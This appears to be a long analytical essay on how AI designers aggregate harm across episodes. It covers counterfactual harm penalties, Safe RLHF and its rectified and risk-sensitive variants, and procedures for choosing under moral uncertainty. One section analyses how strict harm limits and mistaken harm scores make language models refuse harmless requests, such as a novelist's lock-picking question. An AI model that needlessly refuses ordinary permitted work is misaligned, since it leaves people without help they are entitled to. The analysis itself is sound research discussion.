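Suppose the good is a hot meal, worth 1 to either of two neighbours, Ada and Ben. Giving it to Ada outright yields $W = 1$. Tossing a coin for it gives each of them an expected utility of 1/2, so $W$ is 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.25. But if the designer calculates $W$ for each result of the toss and then averages, the coin toss scores only 1. These are the two orders of calculation from the Craftax experiment. Only a designer who averages the utilities before calculating $W$ can give weight to fair chances.

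Fairness between Ada and Ben can also come from taking turns. Suppose a robot makes two trips with one meal each.

| | Ada gets both meals | Ada gets one, then Ben |
|---|---|---|
| $W$ for each trip, added up | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| $W$ for both trips together | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |

Taking turns has value only if the designer keeps a record of who received what across trips, instead of judging each trip alone. The same is true of harm, because a limit of one injury per trip allows a robot to injure the same neighbour every time. A designer who wants to share risk fairly has to add up each person's risk over all the episodes in which that person is exposed.

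### When benefit cannot cancel harm one for one

Offsetting can also happen within a single decision, when an agent harms some people and helps others. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, propose a way to restrict it. They compare each result with what would have happened under a default action, such as giving no treatment. The harm $h$ is the expected amount by which the person would have been better off under the default, counting only the cases in which she would have been better off. Benefit is the reverse. An action's expected gain over the default equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm, so an agent that maximises expected utility accepts one more unit of harm for one more unit of benefit.

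Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. In both cases 80 per cent survive, but the expected numbers per thousand patients show a difference:

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 800 | 800 |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 300 | 400 |
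| Die, but would have survived untreated | 0 | 100 |
| Harm-penalised score, $\lambda = 1$ | 800 | 700 |

The last row uses what Richens and colleagues call the harm-penalised utility,

$$V = U - \lambda h ,$$

where $U$ is ordinary utility, here 1 for survival and 0 for death, and $\lambda$ is the designer's aversion to causing harm. One extra unit of harm now needs $1+\lambda$ extra units of benefit to make up for it. With $\lambda = 1$, Treatment 2 would have to save two more patients for each additional one it killed. Its 100 extra rescues no longer justify its 100 killings.

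Richens and colleagues also applied the measure to a statistical model of the drug aripiprazole, with no treatment as the default. The best dose fell from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day when $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 100. A dose below the most effective one could cut expected harm by 90 per cent while reducing the effect on symptoms by only 2 per cent.

The penalty changes how far benefits can offset harms, but not how much it matters whether harms fall in the same episode. If a hospital adds up its patients' scores, 100 killings reduce the sum by the same amount whether they happen in one episode or in 100. A designer can therefore stop benefits from cancelling harms one for one without adopting a per-episode limit. But $\lambda$, like any finite weight, doesn't forbid harm absolutely. Richens and colleagues define the measure for one action and one user, so adding scores across patients goes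 beyond their definition, and Taurek would reject it.

The result also depends on the default. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo for measuring the harm of a medicine and standard clinical practice for measuring the harm of negligent decisions. Suppose Treatment 2 is already standard practice and its effects are independent of those of Treatment 1. A doctor who switches to Treatment 1 then harms the 16 per cent of patients (0.2 × 0.8) who die under it but would have survived under Treatment 2. The penalty now falls on Treatment 1, so the hospital should keep Treatment 2, which kills a fifth of its patients. The designer of a delivery robot must also choose a default, because the robot's measured harm may depend on whether it is compared with a human porter or an empty corridor.

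## A limit for each answer: safety training of language models

A language model that refuses every request harms nobody, but developers want it to answer, and an answer may spread a falsehood or help someone commit a crime. Each prompt and its answer can count as one episode. The model generates the answer one word at a time, and the episode ends with the last word.

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their preferences as a numerical score, and training changes the language model so that its answers score higher. A single score combines how well an answer follows the request with how safe it is, and the two can conflict. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan follows the request better than a refusal, but the refusal is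 safer.

### Separate scores for help and harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore asked crowdworkers to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The crowdworkers also labelled each answer safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and unsafe otherwise. Asking separate questions raised agreement among them from 62 per cent for a single overall preference to 69 per cent on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety.

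From these data Dai and colleagues trained a reward model, which gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a helpfulness score $R(x,y)$, and a harm model, which gives it a harm score $C(x,y)$. The harm score is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. Their stated aim was a limit on every answer:

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad C(x,y) \le 0 \text{ for every prompt and answer.}$$

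Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every possible answer, so they replaced it with a limit on the average, $\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$, in which a larger $d$ requires a lower average. They enforced this limit with the Lagrangian method's adjustable penalty, as in the Craftax experiment.

Over three rounds of training, the share of answers that crowdworkers considered harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. The limit wasn't the only cause, because before the second and third rounds researchers looked for prompts that still provoked harmful answers and added them to the training set. A limit on the average also can't guarantee a low rate of harm, because very harmless answers can offset harmful ones.

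### How harmless answers pay for harmful ones

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem "safety compensation". In its example, a model's answers to two prompts have harm scores of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model passes, even though the second answer is unsafe.

This is an unusually strong form of offsetting. A clean episode in Craftax adds zero violations to the total, whereas a harmless answer here subtracts from it. Part of the harm model's training objective treats $\sigma(C)$ as the probability that an answer is harmful, where $\sigma$ is the function used in the Craftax gate. On this reading, a score of 5 means a probability of 99.3 per cent, −5 means 0.7 per cent and −10 means 0.005 per cent. If a harmless answer moves from −5 to −10, its chance of being harmful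 falls by less than one percentage point, but the total falls by 5, which is enough to offset an answer that is almost certainly harmful. These probabilities are approximate because the rankings also shape the scores.

Even a consequentialist who lets benefits outweigh harms has no reason to accept this exchange. The helpfulness score already includes the benefit of a good answer, and nobody gains anything when a harmless answer becomes more obviously harmless. The exchange may also make a model worse to use, because training can lower the average by making cautious answers more cautious without changing the dangerous ones.

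Peng and colleagues tested whether this happens. They picked training prompts on which a model's average harm score was already below zero, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make the model safer. In a larger set of training runs, about a third of the 128 answers in each batch were still unsafe in the last steps, compared with a few under the method they propose.

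### Setting negative scores to zero

That method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), removes the credit by replacing every negative harm score with zero before averaging. For a given penalty $\lambda$, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\max(C(x,y),0)] ,$$

together with a term, common in RLHF, that keeps the trained model close to the original. The scores −10 and 5 now become 0 and 5, and their average is 2.5 instead of −2.5. Each round of training has five steps:

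1. The language model answers a batch of prompts, and the two scoring models rate every answer for helpfulness and harm.
2. The algorithm sorts the answers into a safe group, with harm scores of zero or less, and an unsafe group.
3. For safe answers, it changes the policy only in the direction of more helpfulness.
4. For unsafe answers, it combines helpfulness, with weight $1/(1+\lambda)$, and reduced harm, with weight $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$.
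5. It averages the harm scores of the batch, with negative scores set to zero, and raises $\lambda$ in proportion to the result, up to a maximum.

Sorting is necessary because the usual training signal measures whether an answer is more or less harmful than expected. A harmful answer can be less harmful than expected, so setting negative values of that signal to zero would leave some harmful answers unpenalized.

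In Safe RLHF, the penalty can fall once the average is within the limit, but in RePO it never falls, because RePO averages numbers that are at least zero and the result can't be negative. When $\lambda$ is 1, helpfulness and harm have equal weights for an unsafe answer. When $\lambda$ is 15, the maximum for one of the two models in the experiments, harm has 15/16 of the weight. The weight on harm stays below one no matter how large $\lambda$ becomes, so the algorithm never applies the unbounded penalty that its theory requires.

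### What happened in the experiments

In a revised version of the paper, Peng and colleagues report results for two small models. Alpaca-7B is a Llama model from Meta that researchers adapted to follow instructions, and Llama 3.2-3B is a newer, smaller Llama model. They compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which also limits average harm but learns directly from preference pairs.

| Starting model | Training | Change in helpfulness | Average harm score | Safe answers, by harm model | Safe answers, by GPT-4o |
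|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Instruction tuning only | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

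(GPT-4o judged mostly different prompts, including requests for hate speech and malicious instructions, so the last two columns are not directly comparable.)

The Alpaca rows illustrate safety compensation. After Safe RLHF, the average harm score was more than twelve points below the limit of zero, yet 94 answers per thousand were unsafe. RePO had only a slightly lower average but 39 unsafe answers per thousand. On Llama, RePO also had a much lower average than Safe RLHF, so that comparison is weaker evidence about how harm was distributed. SACPO did not meet even the average limit on Llama.

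RePO and Safe RLHF differed in more than the rectified scores, although Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of those scores alone. For Alpaca, their Safe RLHF model was the one Dai's group had released after its first round of training. For Llama, they trained both versions themselves, but RePO's learning rate was two and a half times as high. They also kept the Safe RLHF penalty at 1 or more, so the algorithm went on reducing harm after it had met the limit. The table is therefore better evidence that RePO works well as a whole than it is for the mechanism, which the runs that started below the limit support better.

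### Why the remedy is still an average

The theoretical case for RePO is that an average of numbers that are at least zero can equal zero only if they all do. Holding the rectified average at zero is therefore the same as limiting every answer. If the permitted average is even slightly above zero, the equivalence fails. Three invented models, each with two answers, show what changes and what doesn't:

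| Model | Harm scores | Plain average | Rectified average | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −10 and 5 | −2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Q | 2 and 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| S | −1 and 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The plain average ranks P above S, although only S is free of unsafe answers. Rectifying the scores corrects this, but P and Q now tie, so the designer still treats one seriously harmful answer as no worse than two milder ones with the same total. RePO stops harmless answers from cancelling harm but does not resolve the question of clustering.

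An ordinary language model also cannot meet a permitted average of exactly zero, because it gives every possible sequence of words some probability, however small. If even one prompt has an unsafe answer, the model might produce it, and the strict problem has no solution. Peng and colleagues concede that finding a model that meets this limit may be impossible. Their trained models still gave unsafe answers to about 4 and 9 per cent of the test prompts. In this range, RePO trades unsafe answers against each other, and with a finite $\lambda$ it also trades them against helpfulness.

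As in Craftax, the order of calculation matters. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) also sets negative values to zero, but only after averaging. With a limit of zero, its penalty for the scores −10 and 5 would be max(−2.5, 0) = 0, so the unsafe answer would go unpenalized. The paper limits this problem by using harm scores between 0 and 1. If the average must stay within 0.1, it takes nine answers with a score of 0 to offset one with a score of 1, and no answer can be harmless enough to offset several harmful ones.

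They state that their method enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)", and argue that limiting every answer would mean training against the largest violation, which is brittle. RePO partly addresses this problem because it penalises all the excesses together, not only the largest. But Pandit's group also argues that guarantees for single answers are essential against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, so by that standard a limit on the average is not enough.

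### More confidence in the same average

Another weakness of Safe RLHF is that developers estimate the average from a sample, and the estimate may be too low. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this by dividing their prompts into two sets. They train a model on one set under a deliberately pessimistic limit and test it on the other. For $m$ test answers with mean harm $\bar C$ and standard deviation $s$, the test calculates an upper bound,

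$$U = \bar C + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m} ,$$

where $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the chosen level of confidence. If $U$ is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model, and the developers can go back to the one they had.

Suppose that half of a model's answers score −10 and half score 5, that the limit is zero, and that the developers want 95 per cent confidence. With 20 test answers, $U$ is about 0.5, so the model fails. With 100, $U$ is about −1.2, so it passes, although half its answers are still unsafe. A wide spread of scores makes the test harder to pass only while the sample is small. More testing makes the developers surer of the average, but uncertainty about the average was not the problem in Peng's example.

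### Comparing the worst answers with the worst

The dominance constraint of *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* goes further, because it compares whole distributions of harm. The condition that the algorithm enforces is weaker than dominance. It lines up the harm scores of the trained model and a reference model from lowest to highest, adds up the improvements and ignores the places where the trained model is worse:

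$$\int_0^1 \max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_{\text{new}}(q),\, 0\big)\,dq \ \ge\ \kappa .$$

$Q(q)$ is the harm score that a share $q$ of a model's answers do not exceed, and $\kappa$ is 10 in the experiments. Suppose every answer from the reference model scores 0, while the new model scores −20 on half its answers and 30 on the other half. The improvements add up to exactly 10, so the new model meets the condition, even though half its answers have become unsafe and its average harm has risen to 5. This formula can therefore ignore harm, whereas RePO ignores the credit from harmless answers. The paper acknowledges that meeting the condition doesn't by itself prove dominance, but reports that the neglected losses typically shrink towards zero during training.

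Designers can give more weight to the upper end of the harm scale. With CVaR weights, only improvements among the most harmful answers count, so mild answers can't compensate for severe ones. In tests on Qwen2.5-3B, another small model, the version with CVaR weights gave safe answers 97 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for Safe RLHF. But its average harm was higher, so choosing by average harm would have favoured the model with more unsafe answers. Equal weights did no better than Safe RLHF, at 92 per cent, and a version based on a single percentile reached 88 per cent. These figures come from three runs per version and were measured with the same harm model that guided the training.

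The CVaR version had a small advantage on HarmBench, a separate set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o-mini judged it less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6 per cent of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9 per cent, each plus or minus 7 or 8 points. The CVaR version won fewer comparisons on helpfulness.

Even true dominance would compare only the two models' overall distributions of scores. The new model could still give an unsafe answer that harms someone, on a prompt that the reference model had handled well, if it improved enough on other prompts.

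Limits on average harm remain in use. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, July 2026) applies one without retraining the language model. In the simplest version, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and the software picks the one with the highest value of $R - \lambda C$. The software sets $\lambda$ beforehand, on a small collection of prompts, to keep average harm within the limit. It can still pick an unsafe answer. If $\lambda$ is 2, an answer with a helpfulness score $R$ of 15 and a harm score $C$ of 5 gets 5 points, while a refusal with scores of 1 and −1 gets 3.

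Yet a limit on every answer would be easiest to apply at this stage. The software has a harm score for each candidate before the user sees anything. It could discard all candidates with positive scores and refuse if none were left. The limit would then hold for every answer, to the extent that the harm model is reliable.

### Needless refusals and mistaken scores

A strict limit can make a model refuse harmless requests. Average helpfulness did not fall in the RePO experiments, but the tests were not designed to find needless refusals. The additional prompts for the GPT-4o evaluation concerned physical dangers, hate speech, controversial topics and malicious instructions, and GPT-4o was instructed to put harmlessness first when comparing two models' answers. A model that had become overcautious with ordinary questions could still have done well in this comparison.

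Mistakes in the harm model make the problem worse. Pandit and colleagues describe a user writing a book who asks how a character could realistically pick a lock. The answer is that picking a lock isn't realistic without a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith or wait. The Safe RLHF harm model rated this answer unsafe. It also gave that rating to a refusal to help someone steal government data, apparently because the refusal contained words such as "dangerous" and "unethical".

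They attribute part of the problem to how the harm model learns from comparisons. Five answers to a prompt provide five safe-or-unsafe labels but ten pairs, and in each pair the model has to score one answer as more harmful. If all five are harmless, training the model to separate them can push the score of the least harmless one above zero. Their own harm model learns from labels alone and agrees with human judgements about 92 per cent of the time. But they label any content that could assist malicious use as unsafe, whatever the user intends, so a realistic account of lock-picking would presumably be labelled unsafe even for the novelist.

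False alarms matter more when harmless answers no longer offset harmful ones. Under a limit on the average, a harmless answer with a mistaken score of 2 is outweighed by others with scores of −10. RePO puts that answer in the unsafe group, and training steers the model away from it. The harm models from the three rounds of Safe RLHF classified between 84.5 and 95.6 per cent of test answers correctly. At 95 per cent, with errors equally common among harmless and harmful answers, a thousand harmless answers would include about 50 false alarms.

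The opposite error is more dangerous. If the harm model gives a harmful answer a score of −1, RePO treats it as safe and trains only for helpfulness, which may make such answers more common. Safe RLHF, as long as its penalty is above zero, would still favour answers with lower scores and so keep some distance from the boundary. A designer using RePO can create a similar margin by treating every answer that scores above, say, −2 as unsafe. This catches more harmful answers but also causes more false alarms. Suppose that, per thousand answers, the margin prevents 5 harmful ones and causes 50 needless refusals. It is then worth having if a harmful answer is a hundred times as bad as a needless refusal, but not if it is only five times as bad. The designer makes this comparison when she chooses the boundary, even though a strict limit on every answer doesn't allow for it.

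The harm model may also be given too little of the conversation to detect harm. Dai and colleagues trained and tested on single questions and answers, and left longer conversations for later work. A user can divide a dangerous request into ten questions whose answers all look harmless, and a limit on each answer would allow them all. If the limit is zero, treating the whole conversation as one episode doesn't change how many violations are permitted, so it helps only if the harm model scores the ten answers together.

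## Unsure which rule is right: a vote worked through

Before training a language model, a developer has to choose whether to limit average harm or the harm of each answer, even if she can't tell which limit is morally right. Philosophers have proposed several procedures for making such choices. The three agents from the first example are a good test of these procedures because even the simplest aggregation rules give different verdicts on them. Suppose a designer must pick one of the agents. She knows all the facts and is sure that one of three rules is right, but doesn't know which.

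| Rule | Credence | Harm of A | Harm of B | Harm of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise the total | 0.36 | 10 | 8 | 20 |
| Minimise the mean | 0.32 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Minimise the maximum | 0.32 | 1 | 8 | 1 |

We treat each rule as a moral theory. An agent's choiceworthiness under a rule is the negative of its harm under that rule, so less harm is better.

### The favourite theory and the favourite option

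The simplest procedure, My Favourite Theory, is to follow the most credible theory. Here that is the total, so the designer picks B, even though theories with a combined credence of 0.64 rank C above B.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, object that the result depends on how one divides up the theories. Suppose the designer realises that there are two versions of the total, one that counts harm done during training and one that doesn't, and gives each a credence of 0.18. Both still favour B. But the mean and the maximum are now her joint favourites, and neither permits B, so her choice changes even though she hasn't changed her mind about any harm.

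The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman reply that two theories count as one if a person is certain they will agree in every situation she faces. This makes the division less arbitrary but has a worse consequence, as a variation on an example from MacAskill and colleagues shows. Suppose a designer is choosing only between A and B. She has a credence of 0.02 in the total and 0.98 in power means with exponents above 1.2, spread evenly over 98 exponents. All these power means favour A. But they could disagree in some other case, so each counts as a separate theory with a credence of 0.01. The total is then her favourite theory, and she must pick B.

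My Favourite Option avoids this by choosing the option most likely to be right. In the original vote, C is best or joint best with probability 0.64, B with 0.36 and A with 0.32, so the designer picks C. This procedure looks only at first places, however. MacAskill and colleagues describe a judge who is confident that a defendant is innocent but expects a deadly riot if she acquits him:

| Credence | Best | Second | Worst |
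|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | Convict | Retrial | Acquit |
| 0.34 | Retrial | Acquit | Convict |
| 0.31 | Acquit | Retrial | Convict |

Convicting is the option most likely to be right, by one percentage point, but it has a 65 per cent chance of being the worst. A retrial always ranks first or second.

### Weighing the theories in raw units

Neither procedure depends on how much is at stake. Suppose a doctor has one dose of a drug, and a human patient and a chimpanzee are both about to die. The whole dose would give the human 50 units of welfare or the chimpanzee 100, and half a dose would give each of them 49. She thinks it equally likely that the chimpanzee's welfare counts fully and that it doesn't count at all. Splitting the dose is slightly wrong on both theories, so both procedures exclude it, even though it is the only option that avoids the risk of a serious wrong.

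Maximising expected choiceworthiness is a procedure that can recommend splitting. It multiplies an option's choiceworthiness on each theory by the credence in that theory and adds up the results:

$$EC(a) = \sum_T c(T)\,CW_T(a).$$

Splitting the dose scores (49 + 98)/2 = 73.5, and each of the other options scores 50. For the three agents, the credence-weighted harms are

$$A:\ 0.36\times10+0.32\times1+0.32\times1 = 4.24,$$
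$$B:\ 0.36\times8+0.32\times0.8+0.32\times8 \approx 5.70,$$
$$C:\ 0.36\times20+0.32\times0.2+0.32\times1 \approx 7.58.$$

A has the lowest weighted harm and wins, although none of the three theories ranks it alone in first place.

The choice between A and C depends almost entirely on the total. A is 10 units better on the total, C is 0.8 units better on the mean, and they tie on the maximum. Weighted by the designer's credences, A's advantage is 3.6 units and C's is about 0.26. If the remaining credence were split equally between the mean and the maximum, C would win only if the designer's credence in the total fell below 4 per cent.

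This influence comes from the choice of units. A designer who believes in minimising the mean could just as well state it per hundred episodes. The three means would then be 100, 80 and 20, and the weighted harms would be 35.9 for A, 31.0 for B and 13.9 for C. C would win easily, although the theory still ranks the agents the same way for the same reasons. *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins, 2025) calls this the Scale Problem. A theory can determine that one difference in harm is twice as great as another without determining what number to give either.

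Using the raw units implicitly assumes that a violation in a run of one episode is equally bad under the total and the mean, because the two give the same number there. If the designer instead set them equal for a run of 15 episodes or more, C would win. MacAskill and colleagues find the same problem with total and average utilitarianism. The total view decides almost every real question about population if the two are set equal for a world with one person, and the average view does if they are set equal for a world with $10^{100}$ people.

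### Giving each theory an equal say

Where theories have no common unit, MacAskill and colleagues propose to give each theory influence only in proportion to its credence. They do this by equalising the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. For each theory, the designer subtracts the average choiceworthiness of the options, $\mu_T$, and divides by the standard deviation, $\sigma_T$:

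$$z_T(a) = \frac{CW_T(a)-\mu_T}{\sigma_T}.$$

On the total, the three values are −10, −8 and −20, and their average is −12.67. A is 2.67 above the average, B is 4.67 above it and C is 7.33 below. The squares of these distances average 27.56, so the standard deviation is 5.25, and A's normalised score is 2.67/5.25 ≈ 0.51. The same steps give a standard deviation of 0.34 for the mean and 3.30 for the maximum.

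| | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.89 | −1.40 |
| Mean | 0.32 | −0.98 | −0.39 | 1.37 |
| Maximum | 0.32 | 0.71 | −1.41 | 0.71 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.10 | −0.26 | 0.16 |

Now C wins, but not by much. On this scale A is 1.905 better than C on the total, and C is 2.353 better than A on the mean. If the credence in the total is $p$ and the other two theories share the rest equally, A overtakes C when

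$$1.905\,p > 2.353\,\frac{1-p}{2},$$

which is when $p$ exceeds about 0.38. B wins only when $p$ is above about 0.67.

At the original credences, the choice between A and C depends on the ratio of what the designer loses by choosing C if the total is right to what she loses by choosing A if the mean is right. A is the better choice when this ratio is above 0.32/0.36, or about 0.89. The ratio is 12.5 in raw units, so A is better, and 0.81 with equal variances, so C is better.

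An older proposal by the philosopher Ted Lockhart instead gives every theory the same range between its best and worst options. It also picks C, with a score of 0.64 against 0.62 for A and 0.44 for B. MacAskill and colleagues think this method gives too much influence to theories that sort acts into two groups. Suppose someone has a 1 per cent credence in an absolute ban on lying and otherwise believes in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is 10 billion lives of agony. If she equalises the ranges over all possible decisions, a lie counts as being as bad as that outcome, so she may not lie to a murderer at the door to save her family. A theory that puts most acts at one extreme or the other has a large variance for its range, so equalising variances reduces its influence.

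### Counting only the rankings

Some theories only rank options. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that Kant's ethics may be one of them, because it ranks murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help, but doesn't measure how much worse. For such theories they recommend the Borda rule, named after a voting method. Under each theory, an option scores one point for every option it beats and loses one for every option that beats it. The designer multiplies the option's score under each theory by the credence in that theory, then adds the results.

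| | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.36 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Mean | 0.32 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Maximum | 0.32 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | | −0.32 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

C wins again, but A is now last. In the judge's case, the Borda rule favours the retrial.

No option here beats every other in a head-to-head comparison. B beats A by 0.68 to 0.32, C beats B by 0.64 to 0.36, and A beats C by 0.36 to 0.32, with the maximum ranking A and C equally. Voting theorists have methods for breaking such cycles, and a common one picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest, which is C. MacAskill and colleagues reject every method that always chooses an option that beats all the others when there is one, because a person using such a method can become more confident in a theory and end up with an option that the theory ranks lower. This cannot happen under the Borda rule.

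The procedures that agree on C also do so only for a narrow range of credences. The next table compares the original credences with a credence of 0.40 in the total and 0.30 in each of the other two rules.

| Procedure | Total at 0.36 | Total at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite theory | B | B |
| Favourite option | C | C |
| Expected choiceworthiness, raw units | A | A |
| Equal ranges | C | A |
| Equal variances | C | A |
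| Borda rule | C | B |

Few people could defend the difference between 0.36 and 0.40 in a moral theory.

The choice also depends on which options are on the list. If the designer withdraws B, which wasn't going to win, the choice under both equal variances and the Borda rule changes from C to A at the original credences. With two options, the preferred option leads by the same amount under each theory that isn't neutral, so the credence of 0.36 in the total outweighs the 0.32 in the mean. If she instead adds a second agent with exactly A's record, the Borda choice changes from C to B. Letting the two identical agents share the weight of one would fix the second case. MacAskill and colleagues accept that their account can produce intransitive choices across different situations. This is awkward for a designer because her shortlist may depend on which agents a supplier happened to offer.

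### When one theory outweighs all the others

Expected choiceworthiness has another problem even when the theories share a unit. Suppose the designer gives a credence of 0.01 to a strict prohibition on violations and reduces the other credences in proportion. All three agents break the prohibition, so let it rank them by how often they do, with a weight of $W$ for each violation. In raw units, the weighted harms are now

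$$A:\ 4.20+0.10\,W,\qquad B:\ 5.64+0.08\,W,\qquad C:\ 7.51+0.20\,W.$$

B wins if $W$ is above about 72. If the credence in the prohibition is only one in a million, a weight of about 730,000 is enough for B to win. An absolutist accepts no upper limit on $W$, so any credence above zero can decide the outcome. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Makins calls it swamping and distinguishes it from the problem of infinite values.

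*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a firefighting robot. The robot can protect one collapsed person in an open room or break down the door of another room, where there is a 50 per cent chance that four people are trapped. It has a credence of 0.99 in a utilitarian theory that gives the open room −2 and the closed room −1, and a credence of 0.01 in a deontological theory that gives them −1,000 and −10,000. The expected value is −11.98 for the open room and −100.99 for the closed room, so the robot goes to the open room.

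They call a procedure fanatical at level $k$ if, for any starting set of theories and options, one can add theories with a combined credence of at most $k$ that determine the ranking even if the original theories disagree. They prove that expected choiceworthiness is fanatical at every level, however small, and propose two replacements.

The first is a trimmed mean. For each option, the designer sorts the theories by the value they give it. She drops the lowest ones as long as their combined credence is at most $k$, does the same at the top, and adds up the rest, weighted by credence. With $k = 0.1$, the prohibition drops out for all three agents and A wins, as before. The robot goes to the closed room. Szabo and colleagues prove that this procedure is not fanatical at any level up to $k$ but is fanatical at every level above it. Their formal definition doesn't rescale the remaining credences,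 but a designer should. Otherwise, an option that loses more theories can look less harmful just because its sum has fewer negative numbers.

The second replacement is the weighted median. This is the value with at most half the credence on theories that rate the option lower and at most half on theories that rate it higher. Measured in harms, the medians are 1 for A, 8 for B and 1 for C, so A and C tie. The median is not fanatical at any level.

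Both methods lose some sensitivity to how much is at stake. If C ran 100,000 episodes at the same rate, it would commit 20,000 violations instead of 20, but its median would still be 1, because the theory on which the violations are wrong has less than half the credence. Szabo and colleagues concede that once a single theory has more than half, the median depends on that theory alone, however much is at stake under the others. They lean towards moderate trimming as a compromise. Trimming can still discard unlikely but very bad outcomes, as a comparison from Makins shows. People wear seat belts although they will probably not crash, because a crash would be so bad. Someone who trimmed the least likely tenth of outcomes from each end would not wear one.

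Equalising variances also stops the prohibition from dominating. Dividing by the standard deviation removes $W$, so the prohibition gets the same normalised scores as the total, and C still wins by 0.15 to 0.10. But Szabo and colleagues assume that the theories share a scale, and they deny that differences in magnitude can simply be normalised away. If they are right about the scale, equalising variances discards the prohibition's substantive claim that killing is far worse than the other theories allow. Without a common scale, the size of $W$ has no meaning and the worry about fanaticism does not arise.

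### Can moral theories be compared?

Several philosophers think the whole project fails because of this question. Derek Parfit called the problem of comparison "fatal", and James Hudson concluded that hedging between theories is impossible. Makins separates two reasons for doubt, the Scale Problem and the Reference Problem. The Reference Problem is that "choiceworthiness" may mean different things in different theories, in which case no exchange rate between them exists. Some moral codes don't measure choiceworthiness at all. For example, the Ten Commandments forbid coveting but don't quantify how wrong it is.

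The doctor's case shows that some comparisons between theories are possible. Her two theories agree about everything except the chimpanzee, so human welfare gives them a common unit. The total and the mean share a unit only once someone fixes the number of episodes. Equal variances and the Borda rule don't need a common unit, which is a good reply to the claim that hedging requires one. But this doesn't show that giving each theory an equal say is the correct comparison, and MacAskill and colleagues present it only as a fair way to decide when there is no correct comparison.

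Makins proposes that a person ask how much she would want an option if a theory were true, rather than how much value the theory assigns to it. All the answers are then on one scale, her own. For the three agents, the designer would have to say how much she would mind having chosen C if the total were right, compared with having chosen A if the mean were right. That ratio decides between A and C, and it is better for her to state it openly than to accept the 12.5 that follows from the choice of units. But the ratio would depend only on her own preferences, so a designer who cares little about injuries to strangers could give a small number to every theory that protects them, and the residents would have no reason to accept the result.

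### Unsure about the procedure as well

Since the procedures disagree, the designer may also be unsure which to use. She then seems to need a procedure for choosing procedures, another for choosing that one, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues answer that the regress does end. Even if a person can be unsure at any given level, it doesn't follow that she can be unsure at all levels at once, and people can only think through a few. They suggest going up to the first level at which she has no doubts and following the rule she finds there. They add that everyone who believes in rational choice faces the same regress, including people who reject hedging.

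This convincingly shows that the designer can reach a decision, but it is a weaker reason to trust that decision. Suppose she gives equal credence to four procedures: the favourite theory, expected choiceworthiness in raw units, equal variances and the Borda rule. At the original credences, they pick B, A, C and C respectively, so C has the most support. But counting support this way uses My Favourite Option one level up. The result also depends on her listing the two vote-like procedures separately. If she had treated them as versions of a single procedure, the three options would have tied.

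### Whether to hedge at all

Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, distinguishes two groups who reject hedging. One holds that people should follow the theory they find most probable. The other holds that what a person ought to do depends only on which theory is true, not on her moral beliefs. Brian Weatherson, who belongs to the second group, argues that hedging is a kind of fetishism because someone who hedges cares about being in the right rather than, as a good person would, about the people who might get hurt.

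MacAskill and colleagues reply that a good person cares about both. The designer can want to prevent injuries for the residents' sake and still not know whether eight injuries in one episode are worse than ten spread over ten episodes. She is unsure what concern for the residents requires, so taking that uncertainty seriously doesn't replace the concern.

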